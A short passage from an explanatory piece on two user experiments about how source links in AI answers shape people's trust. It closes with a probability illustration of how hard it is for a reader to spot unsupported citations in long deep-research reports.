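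The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why random links raised trust in one and real links made people more discerning in the other. Ding and colleagues asked participants to write their own questions and rate how much they trusted the answers. Kim and colleagues asked participants to settle on an answer and let them open pages that might contradict Theta. Sources may well reassure people who don't open them, while helping some readers who do to correct their mistakes.

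Neither experiment used a deep-research report or showed people an agent's reasoning trace. Checking a report is a different task from checking a three-sentence answer. Suppose 20 of a report's 100 citations don't support their claims, and a reader opens ten at random. The reader has about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one bad citation and so learning that the report is unreliable, but only a 10 per cent chance of opening the one citation behind the sentence they mean to act on.
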